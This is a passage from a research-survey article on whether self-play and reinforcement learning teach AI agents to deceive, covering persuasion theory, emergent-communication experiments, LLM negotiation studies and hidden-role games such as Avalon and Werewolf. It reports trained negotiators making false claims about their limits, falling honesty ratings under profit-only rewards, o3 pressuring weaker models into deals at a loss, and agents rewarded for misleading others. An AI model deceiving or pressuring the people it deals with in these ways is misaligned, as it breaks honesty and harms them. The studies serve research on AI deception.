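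No other investigation can beat 60%. Because the judge reasons correctly, the judge's beliefs after the report must average out to the original 30%. If more than 60% of the reports raised the probability of guilt to at least 50%, the average would be above 30%.

Listening leaves the judge neither better nor worse off, because the investigation leads to 70 correct verdicts, the same number as acquitting everyone. The judge's beliefs are also all well calibrated. For example, half of the defendants whom the judge considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty.

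Without the duty to report truthfully, the prosecutor would say "guilty" every time, so the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can never gain more from other forms of communication than from this kind of commitment. So a prosecutor who is free to lie cannot win convictions in more than 60% of cases if the judge reasons correctly.

### A listener that is also learning

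These results suggest why self-play is a poor way to learn to lie. A false message earns the speaker a reward only if the listener acts on it, and when their interests conflict, acting on it lowers the listener's own reward. Self-play trains the listener too, so as the lie becomes common, the listener learns to discount it and the speaker's reward for telling it disappears.

At equilibrium, the listener's beliefs are right on average. If it considers a certain kind of claim 60% likely to be true, 60% of those claims are true. A speaker therefore cannot keep making the listener wrong in the same direction. The listener also does at least as well on average as it would by ignoring the speaker, since it always has that option. It can still be wrong in a particular case. The judge, for example, considers 30 innocent people 50% likely to be guilty.

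Lasting deception of that kind needs a listener who does not adapt, which fixed-opponent training provides. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, for example, Cheng and You (2025) trained a language model to persuade a second one whose weights did not change. A speaker can learn a falsehood that a frozen listener will always believe, just as an attacker learned to beat a frozen KataGo.

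### Where the argument breaks down

The argument describes an equilibrium, but training may never reach one. The proof that regret matching approaches an equilibrium applies only to two-player zero-sum games, whereas communication is most useful in games that are not zero-sum. Outside equilibrium, a speaker may benefit from each new lie until the listener adapts.

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies how learning affects Crawford and Sobel's game. The sender is a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each message in each state. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate and sometimes tries others. The receiver doesn't need to learn because it knows the sender's current policy, and it always plays the best response to that policy.

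When the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender learns to communicate even if its first messages are meaningless. In the main version of the model, any outcome that training settles on achieves at least 98% of the benefit of full honesty. Communication remains imperfect because any message might be one of the sender's experiments, so the receiver responds cautiously and the sender exaggerates to compensate.

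When the sender is biased, training never converges. In simulations, the sender uses one message for all states above a threshold. Below the threshold, it reveals the state almost exactly, but it tends to shift to using, for each state, the message it previously used for the next state up, so each message comes to stand for lower and lower states. The receiver adjusts to these shifts, and both players do better than in the best equilibrium that Crawford and Sobel found. The cap on the number of messages applies only to equilibria, although *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls it a limit that no network design can exceed.

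Falling short of equilibrium can therefore mean more honesty. However, Calvano and colleagues could not have observed deception, because their receiver always knows what the sender's words currently mean. A receiver that learned at the same speed as the sender, as a copy in self-play does, would lag slightly at every step of the inflation and keep choosing numbers that were too high. Calvano and colleagues mention simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2023) in which both sides learned and substantial information still got through.

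Real listeners may also reason less well than the theory assumes. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts and to question one another's statements less. This lack of questioning makes them easier to deceive than a copy of the agent that has learned over millions of games to doubt what it is told. The shallower reasoners in Alon and colleagues' study had the same weakness.

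The most important gap in the guarantee is that it protects only the listener that adapted during training, while a system may later talk to people who have never met it. In the case where Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she always claims high ability after enough self-play, but Rayco has learned to ignore her, so nobody is deceived. If a new employer who takes the claim literally replaces Rayco, the same claim gets a low-ability Sally the job.

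Language models could mislead a newcomer in this way because they write in English, whereas agents that invented their own code could not. This could happen even if a model were never rewarded for fooling people, because people might still believe inflated claims that no longer work on its copy.

### Experiments with invented signals

Researchers have tested the predictions about competing interests with pairs of networks that learn a code from scratch. The two are usually separate networks rather than copies of one, so the experiments are not strictly self-play, but both sides adapt, as the theory requires. None of the agents in the experiments below learned from human data.

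*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) describes a version of the biased-adviser game on a circle. The sender and the receiver have target points a fixed angle apart. The sender sends a message, the receiver picks a point, and each loses more the farther that point is from its own target. Their interests are identical at 0°, while at 180° the game is effectively zero-sum because every step towards one target is a step away from the other.

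The agents communicated less as the angle between their targets grew. Communication was negligible from 120° and absent at 180°, as the theory predicts for pure opponents. The partial success at smaller angles matters because earlier experiments with competing agents had found only failures. Below 90°, a sender gains even by revealing everything, because it would then miss its target by exactly the angle between the targets, whereas without messages each player would miss by 90° on average.

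*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports the best known of these failures. Two agents split a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a secret value, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. They took turns making proposals until one accepted the other's latest offer, and got nothing if they ran out of turns. The turn limit varied randomly between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit of 10 the first agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

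The agents could have up to two channels. The proposal channel showed an agent its partner's actual proposal, which bound the partner if the agent accepted. The second channel carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk. When the proposal channel was closed, an agent had to decide whether to accept an offer it could not see. Cao and colleagues trained each agent in some pairs to maximise its own reward, and trained the agents in other pairs, which they call prosocial, to maximise the sum of both rewards. The table shows the share of the highest possible joint reward that the agents earned, averaged over 20 training runs.

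| Channels open | Self-interested pair | Prosocial pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Self-interested agents gained nothing from the symbols. When they could communicate only through symbols, they alternated in taking all the items, and most of their messages were a single symbol repeated. To check for hidden meaning, Cao and colleagues trained another network to guess the agents' secret values from the messages. For self-interested pairs, it got 21% of the first agent's values right and 25% of the second's, compared with 20% for uninformed guessing. For prosocial pairs, in which the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener, it got 26% and 81%.

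Cao and colleagues write that this result agrees with Crawford and Sobel, whose theory they take to predict no communication once interests differ by a finite amount. That overstates the theory, which allows rough communication when the difference is small enough. The bargainers' interests overlapped considerably, because both gained when each item went to the agent that valued it more. The lack of communication may have been a babbling equilibrium that a luckier training run or a different training method would have avoided. But *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 review, reports similar failures of plain cheap talk in other games between self-interested agents.

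*Emergent Communication under Competition* returned to the negotiation game and could not reproduce the findings for the symbol channel. In its experiments, the agent that moved first learned to hide its proposal. Self-interested agents did learn to communicate after the rule for ending a negotiation was changed. The rules of a game can therefore determine whether talk is worthwhile, even if the players' preferences stay the same.

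Competition can improve communication. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) found that pairs of cooperating agents developed a shared language faster, and performed better on new examples, when they competed with another team. But the speaker and the listener were on the same side, so neither had a reason to mislead the other.

In all of these experiments, sharper conflict led to empty messages rather than successful lies, as the adapting-listener argument predicts. The remaining experiment by Cao and colleagues shows a limit to how much adapting protects a listener. They trained one self-interested agent with a community of ten others, of which either one or five were prosocial, and measured how much it earned from the prosocial ones. With one prosocial member and only the proposal channel, a self-interested agent that moved first earned 0.81 of its maximum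 reward. When its partners had name tags, so it could learn to identify them, it earned 0.96. The prosocial agents kept learning throughout, but their reward was the joint total, so they had no incentive to resist a partner who took nearly everything as long as the total stayed high.

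## Training language models to negotiate

Language models can haggle, plead and mislead before anyone trains them to bargain, unlike agents that have to invent their own signals. Most bargaining experiments reward a model for the deal it reaches, whether or not what it says is true.

### Deal or No Deal

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a task that researchers still use. Two players exchange typed messages to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. The players have private point values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each of them. If they fail to agree, both score zero. Because their values differ, both can score fairly well, but they cannot both score 10.

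The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers and trained a small neural network from scratch to imitate them. The network compromised too readily. They then improved it through reinforcement learning, which they call self-play, although the agent trained against a fixed opponent, a frozen copy of the imitation network. When they let both agents learn, the agents' messages drifted away from human language.

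This drift has the same cause as the private codes in Hanabi. The reward depends only on the deal, so two agents that learn together can settle on any wording that works between them. Lewis and colleagues froze one agent to prevent this. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also trained the other agent for one update to imitate human messages.

Some versions of the agent could also plan. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the candidate with the best average result. The table gives average scores, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

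| Version | Agent vs frozen partner | Agent vs person | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning alone earned the agent 1.7 more points against the partner it had trained with, but 0.4 fewer with people. The versions that pursued reward often repeated the same demand in new words. The frozen training partner tended to give in, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The paper gives no margins of error, so the lower score with people may be due to chance, but the gain clearly did not carry over to people.

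The paper is better known for its claim that the agents had "learnt to deceive" by feigning interest in items they did not value and later conceding them. In its one printed example, the agent values only the two hats. It first asks for the hats and four books, offering the person a ball. When the person refuses, it asks for just the hats, and the person accepts. The agent scores 10 and the person 6.

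The evidence for this claim is the researchers' reading of the transcripts. They report "numerous cases" but give no count and no comparison with the imitation-only version. The agent in the example never says it wants the books for their own sake, and it may have asked for them because people often open with a large demand. It also used planning, so even if the tactic was deliberate, it may not have come from reinforcement learning. The example shows that a bargaining agent can benefit from asking for something worthless to it, but not that training taught it to do so.

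### Self-play between copies of GPT-3.5

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to the same task with real self-play. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model pretrained on human text, and in most runs gave it no examples of human bargaining. If the first player's items are worth X to that player and the second player's items are worth Y to theirs, the first player's reward for a deal is

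R = X + λY

With λ = 1 the players share one goal, with λ = 0 each is rewarded only for its own items, and with λ = −1 the game is zero-sum.

In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games with each other. Each game gave two records, one from each player's side. The researchers kept the records with above-average scores and trained the model to imitate them. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. At the start of the mixed game, the average score was only 0.4 points, so they kept the record of any player who scored even one point. The first rounds therefore mostly selected for reaching a deal at all.

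| Objective | Score with a copy | Score with people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 33% → 64% |
| Mixed (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13% → 77% |

Scores rose by a factor of 14 to 17 when the model played a copy of itself and 2.5 to 6 when it played people. These gains look large partly because GPT-3.5 started out unable to follow the rules. Before training, it reached a valid agreement with a copy of itself in only 7% of games, and it often invented items or forgot its own item values. GPT-4 scored 8.8 in the cooperative game and 4.3 in the mixed one without training on the task.

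Liao and colleagues found that the model had learned little about bargaining itself. In mixed games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not rise over the rounds of training. Only 49% of the mixed games ended in a deal that could not have been improved for one player without hurting the other. A newer model that already follows the rules might learn more from self-play, or much less.

Training failed in the zero-sum version, where any uneven deal gives one player a negative score and that player would do better to refuse. Few games produced a positive reward, and the model learned a mistake from them. At the end of a game, each player privately submits a list of the items they are claiming, and the two lists must be compatible. The model learned to list the other player's items instead. Two copies that both do this still submit compatible lists, so, like the agents in the lever game,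 they had learned a convention that worked only with each other. In preliminary games with people, about 95% of negotiations failed.

GPT-4 also checked the messages and proposals for lies about point values, impossible offers and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. The share with any of these problems fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative game. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the 2017 study, which they say found more lying after self-play, although that study never measured a rate. Their own measure combines lies with mistakes, and GPT-3.5 made many mistakes, so the overall fall could hide a small rise in deliberate lying. The results do show that self-play can raise scores in a partly competitive game without filling the conversation with falsehoods.

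### A buyer trained against a frozen seller

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over price. Both the buyer and the seller started as the same model, Qwen3-30B, but only the buyer learned. The researchers used price histories for 930 Amazon products, 802 for training and 128 for testing. Each side had a private limit, and the buyer could make up to six offers. For a purchase at price P, the buyer's reward was

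R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. No deal earned 0. An offer above the budget, or a reply in the wrong format, ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. The software also stopped the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer could not profit from the seller's mistakes in arithmetic.

In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that had a list price of $70 and cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, then told the seller that its maximum was $56 and paid that, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer opened at $10, went up to $25 and bought the cologne for $30. Its reward was (56 − 30)/(56 − 23.24), or about 0.79.

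Liu and colleagues divide the 60 steps of training, each made up of 512 negotiations, into four phases:

1. Up to step 12, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers, and its reward rose.
2. From step 12 to 20, its opening offers were so low that the seller often refused to deal. The occasional bargain made up for the failures, so the average reward stayed about level.
3. From step 20 to 30, it opened a little higher and reached more deals.
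4. From step 30 to 60, its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

They attribute the last phase to more sophisticated persuasion. The buyer did keep the seller talking for longer, but they did not test the buyer with its messages removed, so it may instead have learned which sequence of offers this particular seller would accept.

The buyer's skill carried over to a seller it had not trained with. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer. With the original seller, the trained buyer had earned 0.77 on the test products, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4. The paper also gives 0.41 as the trained buyer's average share of the possible savings in completed deals with GPT-5.4, but the two figures can't both be right, because a quarter of the negotiations ended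 without a deal. If 0.41 is the share in completed deals, the average reward was about 0.31, which is still well above 0.18.

In three other tests, the seller begged, insulted the buyer or refused nearly every offer. The trained buyer's average rewards were 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12 respectively, higher than GPT-5.4's in each case. All three sellers were the model used in training, given new instructions, so the tests covered unfamiliar behaviour but not an unfamiliar model. The begging appears to have lowered the buyer's reward only slightly, which fits its training, since the reward gave no weight to the seller's interests.

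### Which tactics are false statements?

In the cologne transcript, the buyer's $10 offer is hard bargaining. The buyer is stating what it is willing to pay now, and the seller can refuse. The buyer also said that it was "really tight on budget", which is misleading because it had $56 to spend, but too vague to call false. That line closely follows an example in the buyer's instructions, so the buyer may not have learned it through training.

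The buyer offered $30 and added, "I can go no higher," although it could have gone $26 higher. The seller then wrote in its private reasoning that the buyer had "capped their offer at $30", and accepted. The false claim seems to have misled the seller to the buyer's advantage, so it was probably deception as well as a lie.

Training may have made false claims about limits more common, since the untrained buyer had told the truth about its budget. But the seller, which had no training in bargaining, also said it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was $23.24, so the original model could already misstate its limits. Liu and colleagues do not count false limits before and after training, so the only evidence is one pair of transcripts.

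*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) counts similar language in small language models trained to negotiate, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning. In a game based on Craigslist sales, imitation taught the model useful bargaining moves. Reinforcement learning then increased its use of phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" to 13.3% of messages. This increase shows that the model expressed commitment more often, but not that it lied more often, since a final offer can be sincere.

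Sellers can also learn to bargain harder without making false claims. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 to sell contracts with seven to ten terms. Before training, the sellers named specific terms in their first message in at most 26% of negotiations. After training at the higher of two learning rates, the two largest models did so in 77% and nearly 100% of negotiations, and usually named most of the contract's terms. They opened with terms that strongly favoured themselves, then gave up part of that advantage to close the deal. A seller can use an ambitious first proposal to influence the final terms without claiming anything about its own limits.

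### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

The details of the reward can determine whether training produces a tough negotiator or an overly agreeable one. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3 in two stages. Qwen3 first learned to imitate transcripts of self-play, in which copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargained with each other. It then learned by reinforcement learning against a frozen opponent, GPT-4.1, and never played against itself.

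The surplus in a negotiation is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. A price halfway between the two splits it evenly. The table gives two typical results against GPT-4.1 in negotiations where a deal could benefit both sides.

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's share of the surplus as buyer | 22% | 41% | 20% |
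| Larger model's rate of deals as seller | 97% | 49% | 99% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, though in most cases fewer negotiations then ended in a deal. Reinforcement learning reversed both effects. Bergemann and colleagues trace this to a flaw in the reward. The part that measured profit gave 0 both for walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss. Agreeing could therefore earn more than walking away but never less, so the models learned to agree. The smaller model also negotiated with o3-mini, which it had not trained with. When no price could benefit both sides, the smaller model sold at a loss in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

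In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the buyer lost a full point for offering more than its budget, and the share of negotiations in which it did so fell from 10% to 0.1%. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but both show that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce a ruthless bargainer.

Bergemann and colleagues chose a frozen opponent partly because two agents that learn together can settle on degenerate strategies, as GPT-3.5 did with its reversed lists.

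### How frontier models bargain

General-purpose models can bargain without special training. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models from 2025. Each model played every model, including itself, as both buyer and seller. The models' instructions included advice on opening offers, concessions and pressure tactics.

OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles, taking 47% of the surplus as buyer and 77% as seller in deals that could benefit both sides. Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. As seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then made large concessions to close the deal. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and took only 24% of the surplus. Despite these concessions, it also reached the fewest deals in that role.

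In a third of the scenarios, no price could benefit both sides. Sellers facing o3 still sold at a loss in 5% of these cases, compared with at most 0.4% for sellers facing any other buyer. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. A strong bargainer can thus talk or pressure a weaker one into a deal that harms it, without being trained to do so. The tournament did not measure whether o3 made false claims to get these deals.

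Tabacof and Joglekar's October 2026 study covers newer models and 24,192 negotiations. They trained their Gemma 4 sellers against frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, then tested them with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, which also acted as sellers. A score of 1 means the best possible contract for the seller, and a failed negotiation scores −0.3.

| Seller | Average score |
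|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, no bargaining training | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no bargaining training | 0.504 |
| Gemma 4 12B, before training | 0.525 |
| Gemma 4 12B, after training | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4 31B, after training | 0.623 |

The small open model did about as well as the two larger commercial models even before training, so general ability is a poor guide to how well a model bargains. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and these scores do not show how well those would bargain.

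Tabacof and Joglekar also found a new case of an agent that had adapted too closely to its opponents. When they trained the smallest Gemma model at ten times the lowest learning rate, its average score rose. But most of the gain came from negotiations with GPT-5.6 Terra, which is from the same model family as the training buyers, and little came from negotiations with Claude. Testing with only a GPT buyer would have made the improvement look general.

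### Honesty when profit is the only reward

In most of these experiments, the agent's opponent could not learn to distrust it.

| Study | Trained against | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | A frozen imitation of people | Imitation of human negotiations |
| Liao and colleagues | Itself | Pretraining on human text; human negotiations in some runs |
| Liu and colleagues | A frozen copy of the original model | Pretraining on human text |
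| Bergemann and colleagues | Frozen GPT-4.1, after imitating another model's self-play | Pretraining on human text |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | Frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini | Pretraining on human text |

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) compares both kinds of training and measures honesty directly. In each round of its game, a buyer and a seller simultaneously name a price and send a message. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Each side knows only its own private price limit, except in some versions where one side knows both.

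Another model, GPT-5.2, read the transcripts and rated how truthful the agents were about their own limits. On the scale used, 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means fully helpful even when that goes against the agent's own interest.

Five models with no bargaining training, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew both sides' limits and the other side did not. Misleading the other side did not get them better deals. The less informed side got 58% to 70% of the surplus because it made more ambitious opening offers and the informed side conceded more. In tests with GPT-5.2, the less informed side still came out ahead when messages were removed, so the offers explain most of its advantage.

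Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with its own profit as the reward, using two reinforcement learning algorithms. In some runs, they trained only the buyer or only the seller against a frozen copy of the original model. In others, one network played both roles and learned from both.

| What they trained | Opponent | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Frozen original model | −0.35 |
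| Seller | Frozen original model | Up to −0.72 |
| Both: honesty as seller | Itself | −0.24 or −0.43, depending on the algorithm |
| Both: honesty as buyer | Itself | No clear change, or −0.12 |

The first two rows come from games in which the trained side knew both limits, and the last two from games in which neither side knew both, so the table can't be used to tell whether self-play harms honesty less. In one set of runs, the trained seller pushed the average price above the frozen buyer's limit, so the buyer typically paid more than the item was worth to it.

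The judge rated the buyers as slightly more trusting, by about 0.15 points on a similar scale, although game theory suggests that buyers who learn alongside less honest sellers should come to trust them less. Training may have stopped before the buyers adapted to the sellers' dishonesty. Copies of the trained model also closed fewer deals with each other than copies of the original did, and lost up to 14% of the available surplus by comparison.

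The ratings call for some caution because the only human check covered 20 negotiations and was done by one of the researchers, although a second judge model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in nearly the same order. In the published self-play example, the trained model's messages are almost the same bland pleasantries as before training, and only its price demands are more extreme. The judge also saw those demands, so some of the drop in honesty ratings may reflect harder bargaining rather than more false statements.

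Training the buyer alone gave better evidence that words mattered. In one test, training shifted the price in the buyer's favour by 22% of the surplus with messages, but by only 1% without them. The trained seller kept its price advantage without messages, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. Something in the messages helped the buyer get a better price and the seller close more deals, though the test does not separate false claims from honest persuasion.

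These results do not necessarily conflict with the fall in false and inconsistent messages that Liao and colleagues found. GPT-3.5 could barely play its game, so the easiest way to earn more was to stop making mistakes. Qwen3-8B could already reach deals, so it had more to gain from better prices, and misleading the other side was one way it might get them. Its training also included a penalty for straying from the original model, much like the anchor in Diplodocus. Such a penalty can keep a model's English readable, but it does little for honesty when the original model can already mislead.

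## Training agents in hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, some players have a secret they must protect to win, so rewarding them for winning also rewards them for misleading the others. A negotiator, by contrast, can get a good price without lying.

### Why the rules reward misleading play

In five-player Avalon, three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies know each other, while most Resistance players know only their own role. In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. The members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure. Resistance players must choose success, but one Spy can make the mission fail. The Spies win if three missions fail, or if the players reject five proposals in one round.

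A Spy can sabotage a mission only as a member of its team, so Spies need the other players to believe they are Resistance. One Resistance player, Merlin, knows who the Spies are. If three missions succeed, a Spy called the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for the Spies, so Merlin has to influence the votes without seeming to know too much.

A common version of Werewolf has seven players, two of whom are Werewolves and know each other's role. Each night they choose someone to kill, while the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf and the Doctor protects one player. During the day, the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win by eliminating both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors. A Werewolf therefore has to pass as a villager, and may claim to be the Seer.

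In theory, the two teams have nothing to tell each other because their interests are directly opposed. But a villager doesn't know which speakers are on the other team, and ignoring everyone would mean ignoring the real Seer. A Werewolf's false claim can work, like a poker bluff, because an honest player might have said the same thing.

### DeepRole

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that learned five-player Avalon from scratch through self-play. It used a form of counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind the strongest poker programs. DeepRole did not send or read messages.

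There are 60 ways to deal the roles: ten possible pairs of Spies, two choices of Assassin within each pair, and three possible Merlins. DeepRole gives each deal ρ a probability and updates it as the game's public history h grows:

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) · C(h, ρ) · Πᵢ πᵢ(h, ρ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and b(ρ) is the starting probability of deal ρ, which is 1/60. The term πᵢ is the probability that player i would have acted as they did if ρ were the true deal. C is 0 if the history rules out ρ and 1 otherwise.

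C is needed because the product is calculated from each player separately. Suppose a mission with two players fails. They cannot both be Resistance, since one of them must have chosen failure. But the product treats every Resistance player on the mission as having chosen success. That is possible for either player alone, so a deal in which both are Resistance keeps some probability until C removes it.

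DeepRole searches only a short way ahead, because calculating every possible continuation to the end of the game would take too long. It then estimates how likely each side is to win from there, using one of 45 neural networks, each for a different stage of the game.

Serrino and colleagues put DeepRole on ProAvalon.com, where it played 2,189 games with people. The people could chat and knew which players were programs. The table shows how often the fifth player's side won.

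| The other four players | Fifth player | All games | As Resistance | As Spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| DeepRole | A person | 38.8% | 25.6% | 57.8% |
| People | DeepRole | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| People | A person | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |

DeepRole's eight-point lead among copies of itself is well established, because it comes from thousands of games. Its lead among people is less certain, because it played only 80 games with them. It was a Spy in 43 of those games, compared with an average of 32 if roles are dealt at random, and Spies win more often. With the usual mix of roles, it would have won about 58% of its games, about ten points more than a person, with a standard error of about six points. DeepRole was probably better than the average person on the site, and very unlikely to be much worse, even though it played without talking.

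DeepRole also seems to have learned to hide what it knew. In one game, it played Merlin and kept rejecting teams that contained no Spies, which exasperated a teammate who discussed the game in a video. Serrino and colleagues interpret the votes as feigned ignorance. In another game, a human Merlin repeatedly proposed teams without Spies, and DeepRole, playing the Assassin, identified him. Feigning ignorance in Avalon is a bluff, since the rules reward it and experienced opponents expect it. The videos don't show how often DeepRole did it.

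### Why conventions mattered less than in Diplomacy

DORA, which also learned without human data, fared worse with people in seven-player Diplomacy, probably mostly because the games differ. Allies in Diplomacy have to match their support orders exactly, whereas Avalon has only ten possible teams for each mission, and a vote counts even if no one understands the reason for it. Avalon also assigns sides at the start, so players have to find their allies but don't have to agree on a detailed plan with them. A failed mission proves that there was a Spy on the team, whatever the players' habits.

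Serrino and colleagues suggest that another reason is that DeepRole recalculates its strategy during play, which helps it respond sensibly to moves it never saw in training. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DORA also searched during play.

DeepRole still interprets strangers' votes as though those players used its own strategy. When it was the only program on the Resistance side and lost because three missions failed, it had often failed to identify the Spies.

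### A direct reward for deceiving

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) added a reward for deception itself. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot him, and one green soldier collects wood. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to. Nobody can talk, so the blue soldiers have to judge the others by their actions.

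All the agents learned from scratch, playing with and against one another. In four of the eight training runs, red received a bonus of −log ρ for each action a, where

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ_z P(z) π_z(a)

The numerator is the probability that a red soldier would take the action in that situation. The denominator averages the probability of that action over the three teams z, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each team is. If a red soldier would take the action 40% of the time and the average is 20%, then ρ = 2, and red loses log 2, or about 0.69. If the action is half as likely for red as the average, red earns 0.69. Red cannot see the observer's beliefs, so it learns to estimate these quantities.

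Blue soldiers assigned an average probability of 0.62 to the other players' true teams in runs with the bonus and 0.71 in runs without it. A blue soldier that knew only its own team and the number of soldiers on each side would score 0.66. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red agents left blue soldiers worse informed than if they had seen nothing. But the margins of error are 0.08 and 0.07, so even the gap between 0.62 and 0.71 could be due to chance.

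On a scale from −10 to 10, red's average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2. The gain was statistically significant, but red still lost most of its games.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, though it stood to gain from reaching the general unrecognised. An incentive to mislead therefore does not guarantee that agents will learn how. The green soldier did become more deceptive, though it had no stake in the general. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pass for green, so green had to hide its own team to avoid being shot. The researchers also let the soldiers vote to remove a suspect, but the agents never found an effective way to use the votes.

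### Choosing what to say in Werewolf

A language model may choose badly among the things it could say or do. When researchers had GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors 100 times, it correctly reasoned each time that it should choose at random, but it played rock too often. To correct such biases, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, added a smaller network trained by reinforcement learning. The language model works out who is probably lying and writes several possible statements or actions, and the smaller network picks one. The smaller network trained against its current and past versions, and against language models that played in fixed styles.

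The researchers recruited 160 people to test the agent. The table shows how often the seventh player's side won in games with six people.

| Seventh player | As a villager | As a Werewolf | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without the trained network | 29% | 54% | 42% |
| Full agent | 36% | 67% | 52% |
| Another person | 38% | 66% | 52% |

The full agent did about as well as an average person, even though the human players knew which player was the program. It probably did better than the plain language model, but the standard errors of five to eight points leave some doubt.

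The larger gain as a Werewolf could come from better lying or from better choices of whom to kill and whom to vote for, and the win rates do not separate the two. On the first night, for example, the plain model tended to kill the same player, which a Doctor could exploit, while the trained network spread its choices almost evenly. Any improvement in lying would have come from better selection, because the trained network could only choose from statements that the language model had already written.

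*The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) describes a language model that learned from self-play games to rewrite statements so that they had more effect on how the next players responded. The model significantly outperformed earlier methods in Werewolf, its shorter variant One Night Werewolf, and Avalon. Its training rewarded influence, which can be honest or dishonest.

### Separate rewards for listening and speaking

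In the video game Among Us, crewmates go from room to room doing tasks while an imposter tries to kill them. When someone reports a body, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Sarkar, Xia and colleagues trained a small language model to play a text version with four crewmates and one imposter. The model had learned from human text, but not from games played by humans.

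The reward for winning comes too late to teach a crewmate which messages helped, so the researchers added two other signals. Before and after each message, the software asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. The listening signal pushes each crewmate to give a higher probability to the true imposter. The speaking reward is

r = B_after − B_before

where B is the sum of those probabilities over all living crewmates. If a message raises three crewmates' suspicion of the true imposter from 0.3 to 0.5 each, the speaker earns 0.6. An imposter in training gets the same quantity with the opposite sign, so it earns more by drawing suspicion away from itself.

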